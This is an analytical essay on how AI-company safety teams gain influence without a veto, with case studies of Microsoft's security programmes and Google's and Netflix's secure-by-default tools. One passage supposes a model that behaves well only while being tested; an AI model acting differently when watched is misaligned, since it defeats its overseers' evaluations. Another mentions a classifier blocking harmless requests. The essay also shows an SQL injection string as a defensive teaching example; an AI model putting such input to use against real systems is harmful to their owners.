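# Influence without veto power for safety teams inside AI companies

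## What it means to have influence without a veto

A safety team, in the broad sense, is any group at an AI company whose job is to find and reduce the harm that the company's products could do. Safety teams test models before release, build filters and investigate misuse, and they work under titles such as alignment, trust and safety, responsible AI, and preparedness. They work alongside product teams, which build a product, are responsible for meeting its targets and decide what goes into it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have written procedures for deciding on a release. Under most such procedures, a safety team gives advice but someone else makes the decision.

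Like AI safety teams, security engineers, privacy officers and bank risk managers have long had to get products changed without the power to stop them. The common solutions are for senior leaders to order everyone to listen, or for the safety team to become useful enough that product teams come to it on their own.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that can read photographs. A week before the launch, its safety team discovers that the model will work out a stranger's home address from a few holiday photos in about one attempt in five. Retraining the model would take three weeks. Switching off photo uploads would take an afternoon, but they are the feature the company has been advertising.

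A veto is the formal power to stop a launch unless a named superior or the board overrules the decision. If a safety team has a veto, its head can stop a launch by declining to sign. The product team then has to make the case for shipping, and if the chief executive overrules the refusal, it is clear who took the risk.

A safety team is in a weaker position when others only have to consult it. The product team has to hear the finding and answer it, probably in writing, as part of a launch review (a required check before release, whether or not the reviewers can block anything). It can then ship on Friday as planned. The safety team can still escalate, which means taking the disagreement to a more senior decision maker, and it will have a written record to bring. But by then the release date is already public, and the person deciding probably approved it.

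Persuasion alone is weaker still, since nobody has to tell the safety team about the launch. If the team hears about it anyway, it can run the demonstration on the product manager's own holiday pictures, which is likely to work better than a memo. It may also have a filter from another product that refuses questions about where private people live and takes two days to fit. If the filter catches nearly all the attempts, strangers end up about as safe as they would have been with a veto. If the only fix is three weeks of retraining, the team has very little to bargain with.

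All three arrangements may lead to much the same product when the fix takes little time or money. They lead to different products when the fix takes a lot of either and the two sides disagree about whether it is worth it.

### Two routes and three kinds of independence

A leadership mandate is influence that comes from senior leaders ordering others to consult, fund or obey the safety team. The duty to consult in the example is a mild form of it. One instruction from the chief executive covers even the product teams that would rather not cooperate. But a mandate depends on the attention of the person who gave it, and people can comply with it only on paper, reviewing every launch and filing every review without changing the products. When a company's safety structures and procedures do not change its products, this is called decoupling.

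The usefulness route is influence that comes from supplying tools, data or expertise that product teams need for their own goals. For example, nobody has to order a product manager to adopt the leftover filter if it saves the launch. This influence is limited because product teams need only part of what a safety team knows, and the part they need least may be the most important. Safety teams may also end up in the awkward position of reviewing their own work, because the people who wrote the filter are the obvious people to ask whether it works.

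A team is independent when it can choose what to examine, judge it without a stake in the answer, and report its findings without reprisal. It can have any one of these freedoms without the others, so it helps to look at them separately.

A safety team can lose its choice of subject without anyone behaving badly. If product requests fill every hour of the week, the team may judge each one honestly and never look at anything nobody asked about. Its judgement may not be objective when members' bonuses, standing or friendships depend on the launch. This bias need not be conscious, which is why researchers have run experiments on it with auditors. The team's freedom to report depends on what happened to the last person who reported a bad result to senior management. A veto secures none of the three. For example, an official who can block any launch still lacks objectivity if their pay depends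 on launches.

### Where a department's power comes from

The best-known theory behind the usefulness route is the strategic contingencies theory of power. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled in 1989 that it began with a footnote in an American textbook about a forthcoming book by the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier argued that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. His standard example was a French tobacco plant, which O'Byrne describes in a dissertation on power between departments. Machine breakdowns were the plant's only significant uncertainty, and only the maintenance engineers knew how to deal with them, so the engineers had far more power than their formal position gave them.

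In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues treated an organisation as a system of departments that depend on one another, and asked what gives one department power over the rest. They defined a contingency as something in one department's work that affects what another department can do. A department gains power over others by controlling contingencies that are important to them, and that control comes from a combination of three conditions.

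- **Coping with uncertainty.** O'Byrne sets out three ways to do it: prevent the trouble, forecast it so that others can plan, or absorb it when it arrives. For an AI company these might be training a model to refuse a class of requests, predicting which tricks users will try, and handling abuse complaints so that the product team never sees them. The power comes from the coping. A department that merely faces a lot of uncertainty gets nothing for it.
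- **Centrality.** This has two parts. Pervasiveness is the number of other departments a department's work connects with. Immediacy is how quickly the organisation's main work would suffer if the department stopped. A finance office may touch everyone through its budget system, yet production could carry on for some time without that system. A small purchasing unit may have few connections and still halt a factory within days.
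- **Nonsubstitutability.** Nobody else can do the job. The enemy here is routine: a programme of preventive maintenance would have cost Crozier's engineers much of their control.

In *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974), Hinings, Hickson and colleagues tested which conditions give departments power within a firm. They studied seven manufacturing firms, according to Dulz's 1976 doctoral study, *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence*. Hickson explains that they chose small breweries and packaging factories because each had the same easily understood set of departments, which made comparison possible. No single condition was strongly related to power by itself, but all four mattered in combination, with coping first, followed by immediacy, nonsubstitutability and pervasiveness.

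Seven firms is a small sample for a theory that people apply to every kind of organisation. Production was the most powerful department in the 1974 sample, but the sociologist Charles Perrow had found that sales was the most powerful in other industrial firms. Hambrick's *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981) supports the theory and suggests why such results differ. It found that executives had high power when they coped with the dominant demand of their industry, and that the firm's strategy also affected this pattern. The theory therefore doesn't imply that handling safety will give a team power. In a company that fears its rivals, the people who make the model more capable will hold the critical job, though that might change after a lawsuit and change back a year later.

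Dulz surveyed 48 executives in twelve manufacturing firms. Departments were seen as powerful by others when their tasks affected other departments and when others thought them critical. Perceived task difficulty and uncertainty were not significantly related to power, which is discouraging for anyone who expects to be heard because their work is hard.

Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a version of the theory in which coping, centrality and nonsubstitutability give a department power to the extent that it controls the contingency. Under that version, a safety team that hands over its filter, code and all, gives up some of its leverage. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argue that a department's power comes from its place in the workflow of the whole organisation,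 rather than from the balance of favours between two departments. A team that every launch must pass through would then have influence even over a product team that owes it no favours.

The most damaging evidence is Ran Lachman's 1989 follow-up, which O'Byrne reports. Lachman measured the same conditions and the same departments' power twice, two years apart. At each date the conditions correlated with power, as the theory requires. But once Lachman controlled for earlier power, changes in the conditions did not predict later power. The best predictor of a department's power was the power it already had. Lachman suspected that coping, centrality and nonsubstitutability are signs of power rather than its source, because strong departments get hold of the critical work.

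If that is right, the theory describes a powerful department fairly well but is a much less reliable guide to becoming one. A safety team might make itself useful for two years and find its standing unchanged. O'Byrne also discusses work by Cathy Enz, who found that departments had more power when their values resembled those of senior management, and who argued that managers' values shape which problems they see as critical. Being useful and sharing leaders' values are therefore connected, because leaders have a large say in what counts as useful.

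### Two imagined teams

One example is a team that runs a misuse classifier, a program that screens what users ask of a model and blocks requests that look like fraud or weapons work. Business customers will not sign without it, and every product in the company sends its traffic through it. If it breaks, the product either goes down or runs unprotected within minutes, so the team's immediacy is very high. The team is weakest on substitutability, since an outside vendor might sell something similar and a determined product team might write its own.

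According to the theory, this team should do well. Its engineers sit in planning meetings months before a launch because the product team has to reserve capacity with them. The holiday-photograph problem could come up in those meetings, while it is still easy to fix.

A safety team that builds the classifier for a product could in principle refuse to connect it until the product team retrains the model. But that would look like a strike and give the product team an excellent reason to build a replacement, so the safety team can't use most of its leverage. It spends its week on speed, reliability and complaints about harmless requests that the classifier blocked by mistake. The team has good access but little choice over what it works on, and when someone asks whether the classifier is good enough, it is reviewing its own work.

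A safety team might consist of four researchers who write long reports on what the company's next model might do, such as help an amateur with a dangerous pathogen or behave well only while being tested. These reports create uncertainty for the product team because they describe dangers that nobody's schedule accounted for. If the researchers stopped writing, no product would break, and it might be months before anyone noticed. They may be extremely hard to replace, but in the 1974 study, being hard to replace did not by itself give departments much power.

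*Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay for Brookings, takes a more hopeful view of scarcity. It cites an accomplished AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay argues that such people have unusual power over their employers, and gives the example of staff who threatened to leave together after a board fired their chief executive, and who won the executive's return. But it concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets. The people with these scarce skills are also mainly those who build models. Risk researchers share this power when the builders side with them, but the builders have causes of their own, as their campaign to bring back the chief executive shows.

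Unlike the classifier team, the report writers choose their subjects and have no product of their own under judgement. But to get a launch changed, they need someone to attach a consequence to their report. If the chief executive rules that no model ships until the report is finished and the product team has answered it, the report becomes urgent. The product team then depends on the report writers because of the rule, not because their work is useful, so they could lose their influence if the rule changes.

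At least in these two cases, a team gains power through much the same things that reduce its independence. How far real teams avoid this trade-off is an empirical question.

### Whether a safety team should have a veto

The best reason for a veto is that some harms never become the product team's problem. Suppose someone uses an AI product to find the address of a stranger in a holiday photograph. The stranger is not a customer, will not cancel a subscription and may never learn how the address was found. Strategic contingencies theory gives no reason to expect a team that protects such people to have much influence, because the team is not coping with any uncertainty that others in the company feel. A veto can stop a launch even when no one else in the company feels that uncertainty. It can also have an effect without being used, because a product team that knows its launch can be blocked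 will tend to consult the reviewer early and fix problems quietly. A short record of vetoes may therefore mean either that the reviewer is powerful or that it is too timid to use the veto.

One argument against giving the head of safety a veto is that it changes who gets the post. A chief executive can accept someone stubborn and alarming as an adviser, but will be tempted to choose someone milder if that person could halt the company's largest launch of the year. The fair comparison is therefore between a milder person with a veto and a more perceptive or more cautious person without one. Someone who spots a problem and has to argue about it may do more good than someone who could block the launch but sees nothing wrong with it.

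The argument is sound within limits, but it relies on reasoning about incentives, not on data about actual appointments. It also depends on who appoints the veto holder. If an outside body does, the chief executive's preference for someone comfortable to work with matters less. Companies also choose their advisers, and can ignore a stubborn one.

In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, Salancik and Pfeffer give a different reason for doubting formal authority. They argue that political power keeps an organisation in line with its own reality, while authority, regulations and centralised control tend to shield it from the demands of its surroundings. A reviewer who never has to convince anybody can stay wrong for a long time. But their argument concerns demands that put pressure on the organisation, and harm to outsiders may not do that until it is too late to prevent.

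Using a veto also antagonizes people with deadlines, and product teams that expect refusals have a motive to share less of the information the safety team needs for its reviews.

Much of the disagreement over whether safety teams need a veto is about how companies usually go wrong. If they ship dangerous products mainly because nobody noticed the danger, then expertise and early access are more useful than the power to block a release. If they notice the danger and ship anyway, an adviser can only put a warning on record, and some form of authority would have been needed to change the outcome. Both things happen, and an outsider can't tell from an organisation chart which is more common in a given company.

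### Four questions for any case

Titles, headcounts and published procedures are poor evidence of influence. These questions get closer to it.

1. **What changed at a cost to the product?** Safety teams and product teams often want the same thing, and a change that everyone welcomed says little about who has influence. A late release, a missing feature or lost revenue says more.
2. **What happened when interests conflicted?** A team can go for years without a serious disagreement. The telling moment is the one at which the product team wanted to go ahead, the safety team did not, and somebody had to choose.
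3. **Did the influence outlive its sponsor?** For a team with a leadership mandate the sponsor is an executive, who may leave or lose interest. On the usefulness route it is the product team's need, which ends when the company buys the tool elsewhere or the problem becomes routine.
4. **Could the team still report bad news?** The evidence to look for is an unwelcome finding that reached someone able to act on it, and what became of the people who sent it.

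## Microsoft: security by order of the chief executive

In January 2002 Bill Gates told every Microsoft employee to put security ahead of new features. Satya Nadella repeated the instruction in May 2024, a month after a government review found the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's record between the two orders shows how much a mandate from leadership can change and how long the change lasts.

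Gates was chairman and chief software architect in 2002, while Steve Ballmer was chief executive. Both men stood behind the order.

### From a small team to a company-wide order

In 2001 a small Microsoft group called the Secure Windows Initiative made itself useful to individual development teams by working with them to make their features harder to attack. Michael Howard, one of its engineers, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but did not scale. Teams kept asking the same questions, so Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, put the answers in a book.

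That year two worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves), Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products, and some customers began to rethink their use of its web server. In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and left him a copy of the book. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, was already planning a company-wide programme, and the memo followed in January. Gates listened to the team because of its expertise, and the worms gave him a reason to act on what he heard.

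The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had done a terrific job of adding features, but that the features would not matter unless customers trusted the software. When features and security conflicted, he wrote, "we need to choose security." He made the commercial argument that without trust, customers would not buy Microsoft's later products. The Register was unimpressed, and noted that Gates's own example of good practice, a change to the Outlook email program, had come only after years of public humiliation.

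Then Microsoft stopped work on Windows. Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, reported that more than 8,500 engineers put their projects aside for two months, and that the effort had cost over $100 million by July. Microsoft (2003) later said that more than 11,000 engineers had taken part for ten weeks, in a company of about 50,000 people. By either account, it is hard to imagine Howard's group persuading product teams to give up so much time and money.

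The halt also changed the product. Windows Server 2003 was already in beta testing, and some customers were running it. Its developers removed a feature for discovering other devices on a network, and switched off or restricted more than 20 services that would previously have run by default. The built-in browser now treated every website as untrusted until someone changed the settings. Some of these changes barely affected customers, since a server has little use for device discovery. Microsoft compromised on certain old features that customers still depended on. The developers would have preferred to remove them, but left them in the product, switched off.

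### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft could not stop development for ten weeks for every product. In July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, it launched the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which spread the same security work across each product's whole life. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes six phases.

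1. **Requirements.** The product team asks the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release.
2. **Design.** The product team works out which parts of the software an attacker could reach. It then builds a threat model, which sets out what an attacker might want, how they might get it and what would stop them. The security team thought this the most valuable step of all.
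3. **Implementation.** Developers follow coding standards, review one another's code and run tools that scan it for known kinds of error. They also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks.
4. **Verification.** While customers try the beta version, the product team holds a "security push" of further code review and testing, which takes in old code carried over from earlier versions.
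5. **Release.** The central security team carries out a final security review.
6. **Response.** Staff trace reported flaws to their causes and adjust the training, tools or process.

Microsoft made the SDL mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. A stand-alone game for small children was exempt. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the requirement covered about 90 percent of products and that the directive came from Gates and Ballmer.

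Much of the SDL consists of services that a product team might have wanted anyway, such as training, scanning tools and an expert to call, but the mandate required teams to use them. The central team was kept deliberately small, and its advisers helped product teams solve their own problems instead of doing it for them. Google and Netflix later relied more on the tools themselves.

### Who could let a product through

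The final security review was where security could stop a launch. Reviewers sent the product team a questionnaire and interviewed its members. They rechecked bugs that the team had classed as irrelevant to security. For a major release, they also attacked the software themselves. Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was meant to give the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would stand up to attack, not simply a pass or fail.

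Microsoft's later documentation is more definite. According to *Phase 5*, a product team that could not meet a requirement had to ask its security adviser for an exception. The adviser could grant one if the overall risk was tolerable, and the team then had to fix the problem in the next release. If the adviser refused and the two sides could not agree on a compromise, the product could not ship, and the team had to either meet the requirement or escalate to higher management. To escalate, the adviser and the team wrote a joint report, which typically went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy.

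This is close to a veto. The adviser could hold up a release, and the product team could not overrule the adviser by itself. But the documentation does not specify which of the two executives had the final say. If it was the head of the business unit, the person responsible for the revenue could approve the release over the adviser's objection. The number and outcomes of escalations would be better evidence of the adviser's power than the wording. Microsoft also cautioned that the published version was not the exact process it followed internally.

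The adviser's position was also awkward because they had to certify a project they had guided since its first planning meeting, which amounted to reviewing their own work. They did at least belong to a team outside the product group.

Microsoft's *Appendix T* (2012), which covers teams that release software in short cycles, gives as a guiding principle that teams should not spend so much time on security that it significantly slows their work on features. Some requirements could wait up to six months. This is reasonable advice for a team that ships every few weeks, and nobody would have followed the older rules at that pace. But it departs from Gates's instruction ten years earlier to choose security over features.

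### Fewer security bulletins

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw in a product that customers already use. In 2004 Microsoft released these before-and-after counts, taken from a progress report by Gates.

| Product | Periods compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale, critical and important bulletins only | 40 | 9 |
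| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

A year later, Lipner and Howard made the same comparisons over different periods. Naraine reported their Windows figures as 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard also noted that the web server in Windows Server 2003 had needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that was not installed by default.

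These are large drops, and the SDL probably accounts for part of them. But the comparison has no control group. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 went on sale three years apart, had different numbers of customers, and had different people looking for flaws in them. The database and email figures compare each product with an earlier version of itself, after outsiders had already found many of the easy flaws. Microsoft's yearly bulletin total was also falling before Gates's memo. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) gives 100 bulletins for 2000 and 60 for 2001. The total rose to 72 in 2002, the year of the halt, and Naraine gives 51 for 2003 and 45 for 2004.

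The counting also has problems. Windows 2000 came out under an older severity scale, so Microsoft had to re-rate its bulletins for the comparison. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) says it applied the same rules to both products, but the company was rating its own earlier bulletins. Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned* reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, disputed the result. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows flaws, told Redmond Channel Partner that bulletin counts were not a trustworthy indicator because Microsoft fixed some problems in service packs without documenting them.

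Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to make conclusive claims. Howard was less cautious in *How Do They Do It?*, which puts the reduction in security defects at 50 to 60 percent and credits executive support and education. The halt in development is better evidence of influence than any of these numbers, because product teams plainly gave up development time for security.

### The break-up of the Trustworthy Computing group

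In September 2014, a few months after Nadella became chief executive, Microsoft broke up the group that ran the programme. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that about 2,100 people lost their jobs in that round of cuts, including an undisclosed number from the group. The group's remaining staff moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division or the legal department.

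Scott Charney, the group's head, defended the change as his own design, so it may not mark the start of the decline. In Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014), he argued that processes built for boxed software on a three-year schedule did not suit cloud services that changed constantly. The security staff would keep company-wide responsibility for the SDL while working inside the engineering division that mattered most. Christopher Budd, who had spent about a decade in Microsoft's security response work, agreed in *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014). He said most of the important changes had come before a separate group existed, and that embedded staff could influence a design before anyone had to request changes to it.

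That is a fair argument for the usefulness route, but the route also makes security staff less independent. Those in the Cloud and Enterprise division now worked for the business whose products they had to judge, at a time when Nadella had staked the company's future on catching up with Amazon in cloud computing.

### Andrew Harris's warnings

Most of what is known about what happened next inside the company comes from Andrew Harris, a former employee whose account ProPublica published in 2024. Harris joined Microsoft from the US Defense Department in 2014 and investigated break-ins at its most sensitive customers. While investigating one in 2016, he began to suspect Active Directory Federation Services, a product that lets employees sign in once and then use nearly everything they need.

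The product issues a signed digital token that other services accept as proof of identity. An attacker who broke into a customer's own server could copy the key that signs the tokens and then forge a token for any user, including in the cloud. The forgeries would look like ordinary sign-ins and leave very little trace.

Harris took this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company must fix. Its staff declined to require a fix, arguing that an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server, and that this was the security boundary that counted. The term "security boundary" had no formal definition at the time.

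Harris then asked the team that managed the sign-in products to tell customers to switch off single sign-on as a stopgap until a proper fix was ready. By Harris's account, the team agreed that the problem was huge but would not agree to move quickly. A product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers. The other objections were about business, and Harris recalls hearing that the refusal "was a business decision, not a technical one." Without single sign-on, federal employees could not use their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud, and Microsoft was competing for a Pentagon contract worth billions of dollars. The feature was also a selling point against a rival, Okta.

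In 2017 an outside firm, CyberArk, published the same flaw and showed how to exploit it. Harris went back to the product team, the response center and supervisors, including the corporate vice president who oversaw the response center. They told Harris to take it up with the response center again. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that a forged token also got around multifactor authentication, the extra code or prompt meant to stop someone with a stolen password, but that changed nothing either. Harris left in August 2020. Four months later news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used the flaw to take data from US federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

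Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus. It also said that it weighs the disruption to customers, how easily attackers could exploit a flaw, and what other protections exist. Some evidence supports this reply. A researcher at the security firm CyberArk recalled that when it described the flaw to a private group of experts, including at least one from Microsoft, the others asked what the big deal was. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that attackers had used the technique in only 15 percent of the 60 cases identified by then.

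The account of the conversations with the product team comes mainly from Harris's memory, and Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor. But three former colleagues remembered Harris describing the refusal at the time, and the New York Police Department confirmed that it had discussed the flaw with Harris and acted on it. The business motive is therefore quite well supported, although the exact wording of the conversations is not.

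Harris was free to investigate and complain, and the bad news reached a vice president. But nobody outside the product group and the response center had the job of settling the disagreement. Harris said Microsoft had nothing like an inspector general.

The SDL's near-veto did not help Harris because it applied only to releases. A product team has to act to get through a launch review and ship. Harris wanted a change to a product already on sale, so the product group could prevent it by doing nothing.

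### The review board's findings

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The US government's investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that the attackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how they got it.

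The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul." It said Microsoft's decisions reflected a corporate culture that gave low priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. It found that Microsoft lacked security controls that other cloud companies had. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving a public statement about the cause of the intrusion uncorrected for months after admitting to the Board that the statement was inaccurate.

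The State Department discovered the break-in because it had bought a premium Microsoft licence that included detailed access logs, which customers on cheaper licences could not see. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic logging at no extra charge, and that Microsoft's leaders consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved.

### Lost attention or a mandate with limits?

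One explanation for the decline is that leaders stopped paying attention. Former employees told ProPublica that the 2002 memo was transformational at first and product divisions became more responsive to the response center, but its influence then waned. Nate Warfield, who worked at the center from 2016, said that by the late 2010s people in the cloud business won promotion by releasing something new, not by fixing security bugs. The center was also understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month.

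The other explanation is that the mandate never bound product groups when serious revenue was at stake. The events of 2002 don't rule this out, because improving security then also protected revenue. Worms were driving customers away, and Gates justified the programme as a way of keeping them. The halt was expensive, but it was meant to protect sales. When security threatened something customers depended on, as with the old Windows features, Microsoft looked for a compromise even in the mandate's best year.

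The second explanation seems closer to the truth, although the two overlap. Leaders' attention did shift, but because the source of revenue had shifted. Strategic contingencies theory would similarly predict that the security team would be powerful while it handled the company's most pressing problem, and would lose influence once that problem was competition from Amazon. The mandate could still seriously disrupt product teams' work, as the ten-week halt shows. But this history contains no clear case of security winning when that meant sacrificing a major contract, and in the Harris case it lost.

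### The Secure Future Initiative

Nadella renewed the order on 3 May 2024 in *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024), a memo to staff that Microsoft also made public. He cited the Board's findings and told employees who faced a choice between security and another priority to "do security." CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* noted that the memo echoed Gates. The programme behind the order is the Secure Future Initiative, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months.

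That is roughly fifteen times the labour of the 2002 halt, by Microsoft's figures for both. But the technology writer Paul Thurrott, in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, rejected the company's claim to the largest security effort in history, because this time it had not stopped development of its main products. A company with over 200,000 employees can assign many people to security without asking any product team to give up a feature.

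The Board had recommended that Nadella hold senior officers accountable for a security plan. Executive pay is the obvious way to do that, given what Warfield said about promotions. According to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*, every employee now has a security priority tied to performance reviews. The effect depends on how much money is involved, especially for the executives who run product divisions, because bonuses based mostly on growth will still encourage them to favour growth.

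Another remedy is to put deputy security chiefs inside product divisions, which has the same trade-off as Charney's reorganisation. The deputies can learn about a plan like the one for the sign-in product early enough to change it. Whether they can oppose it depends on who sets their pay and whether they report to the head of the division or to the company's security chief.

The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth in the series, lists three that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft sets the objectives and grades its own progress. The main reported results are stronger identity checks, safer default settings and faster detection of attacks. These are worth having, but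 few product managers would oppose them. A harder test would be another case like Harris's, in which an employee reports a flaw in a popular product while a large contract is pending.

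## Google and Netflix: security built into developers' tools

Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a product team had to work with a security adviser until release. Google and Netflix put more of their effort into the tools that developers use to write and run software, so that most developers get a secure result without talking to a security engineer. This is the most successful example of security teams gaining influence by being useful, and Google has published figures on how well this approach works.

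### Netflix's paved road

A paved road is a supported way of building software that is easier than the alternatives. The phrase comes from Netflix, where Jason Chan ran information security for many years, according to the editor's introduction to Chan's *Security for High Velocity Engineering*. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes Netflix's version as a set of libraries, tools and self-service applications that make developers more productive and more secure.

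One of these is a standard library for signing users in. Netflix's security engineers hardened it against attack and also made it easy to debug and gave it good logs, so that developers can see who is using their application and help customers who run into trouble. Even a developer with no interest in security has reasons to choose it.

Netflix did something similar for its studio business's applications. Hasnain's *The Show Must Go On* quotes the company as saying that a team could go from an empty project to a working application on the internet, with sign-in already handled, in a little under ten minutes. Teams outside the studio business became interested too, and they didn't necessarily care that the original purpose was security.

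Netflix says the paved road saved days or even weeks per application, partly through automatic setup and partly through a lighter security review. It describes its security work as building guardrails instead of gates, but a lighter review is only a reward if the full review is slow and teams can't ignore it. The paved road was therefore more attractive because teams that didn't use it still faced a gate.

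Thomas (2022), a Netflix engineer, warned in the talk *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* that some attempts at paved roads lead to dead ends, and urged security teams to bring in product managers. Developers can often use something else if a tool annoys them, so a security team that takes this approach has to find out what they want.

These accounts are mostly about convenience and adoption. The evidence that such tools reduce the number of flaws comes from Google.

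### A database library that prevents injection

Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, calls the company's approach safe coding. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024), Kern argues that training and testing alone can't keep software secure. A large program may contain thousands of places where a small mistake creates a flaw, and even an expert will eventually make one. Tests and scans find only some of these mistakes, usually after the code is in the product. Kern concludes that developers' tools should make such mistakes impossible.

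SQL injection is a good example. SQL is the language in which programs ask databases for information. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The developer builds the request by joining some fixed text to whatever the customer types:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + typed + "'"
```

If the customer types `Smith`, the database looks for orders under Smith. But an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1`, and the database then receives this:

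```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's orders. The attacker's text was supposed to be a name, but the database read part of it as an instruction.

The standard remedy is to write a question mark where the name should go and send the name separately, so that the database never reads it as an instruction. Developers have long had this advice, but they have to remember it every time, and a reviewer often can't check it by looking at one line. Text may pass through several parts of the program before it reaches the database, and nothing in the text shows where it came from.

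*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains how Google solved this with types, the labels that programming languages attach to values. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that supplies a value of the wrong type. Google's solution has four parts.

1. **A new type.** Google's engineers created a type called TrustedSqlString for text that is safe to send to a database as an instruction.
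2. **A restricted way to make it.** Developers can assemble such a value only from trusted pieces, chiefly text that a programmer typed into the source code. The tool for building it has no function that accepts anything a user typed.
3. **A library that accepts nothing else.** The database library's query function takes a TrustedSqlString and rejects ordinary text.
4. **A check on the old route.** An automatic check blocks code that calls the unprotected database function directly, and the error message should point the developer to the safe version. A developer who really needs the old function must ask a team of experts to add that part of the program to a list of exceptions, and the experts review it first.

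With these in place, the shop's developer gets an error when compiling the code, replaces the surname with a question mark and carries on, without anyone in the security team needing to know.

A determined programmer could still get around the protection by typing a table of all the letters into the source code and using it to rebuild an attacker's text one character at a time. Kern calls this a minor problem in practice because such code looks obviously wrong. Safe coding protects well-meaning developers from mistakes but offers little protection against sabotage. It also relies on experts reasoning correctly, usually without a formal proof, about the small pieces of code that everyone else depends on. Those experts may be judging a library that their own team built, although outsiders who find and report flaws provide some independent check.

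The list of exceptions gives experts a veto on a very small scale. An expert can refuse to let a piece of code into the product, and the developer can't overturn the refusal by arguing well in a meeting. This causes less resentment than a veto over a launch because the developer almost always has another way to do the same thing. Kern says having that alternative matters a great deal. The checks deliberately make risky code harder to write, and developers will tolerate that only if they almost never need to write any.

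### Cross-site scripting at Google

Google used the same method against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code into a web page so that it runs in another person's browser. For example, a comment on a website might contain hidden code that copies the private messages of anyone who views the comment. Google created types for text that is safe to include in a page, and page-building tools that neutralise dangerous text automatically.

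About ten years before Kern's 2024 article, Google typically found tens of these flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. By 2024 the number was in the low single digits a year across all applications built on the new tools. *Safe Coding* gives a lower figure of less than one report a year, averaged over several years, for hundreds of applications combined. The two figures may cover slightly different things, since the 2024 figure allows for older components that Google had exempted from the new rules. Google Photos, whose developers used the tools from the start, had never had a report. Applications using the protected database libraries had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection flaw.

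These are Google's own counts, and they cover only reported flaws, so some may remain undiscovered. They are still more convincing than Microsoft's falling totals of security bulletins, for two reasons. Google's tools reject the exact code that causes the flaw, which gives a specific explanation for the drop. The drop can also be roughly compared with the rest of the industry, where cross-site scripting and SQL injection still ranked second and third on a 2023 list of stubborn software weaknesses.

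### Memory errors in Android

Memory errors are another common source of serious flaws. A program might read past the end of a list, or use memory after handing it back to the system. C and C++ leave developers to avoid these errors themselves. Rust, a newer language that is also suitable for operating systems, prevents nearly all of them. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after handing it back, and a running program raises an error instead of reading past the end of a list.

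Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code in about 2019. It cited the rising cost and complexity of managing memory errors, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why*. The team did not set out to rewrite the old code. Google (2022) reported that Rust made up about 21 percent of the new low-level code in Android 13.

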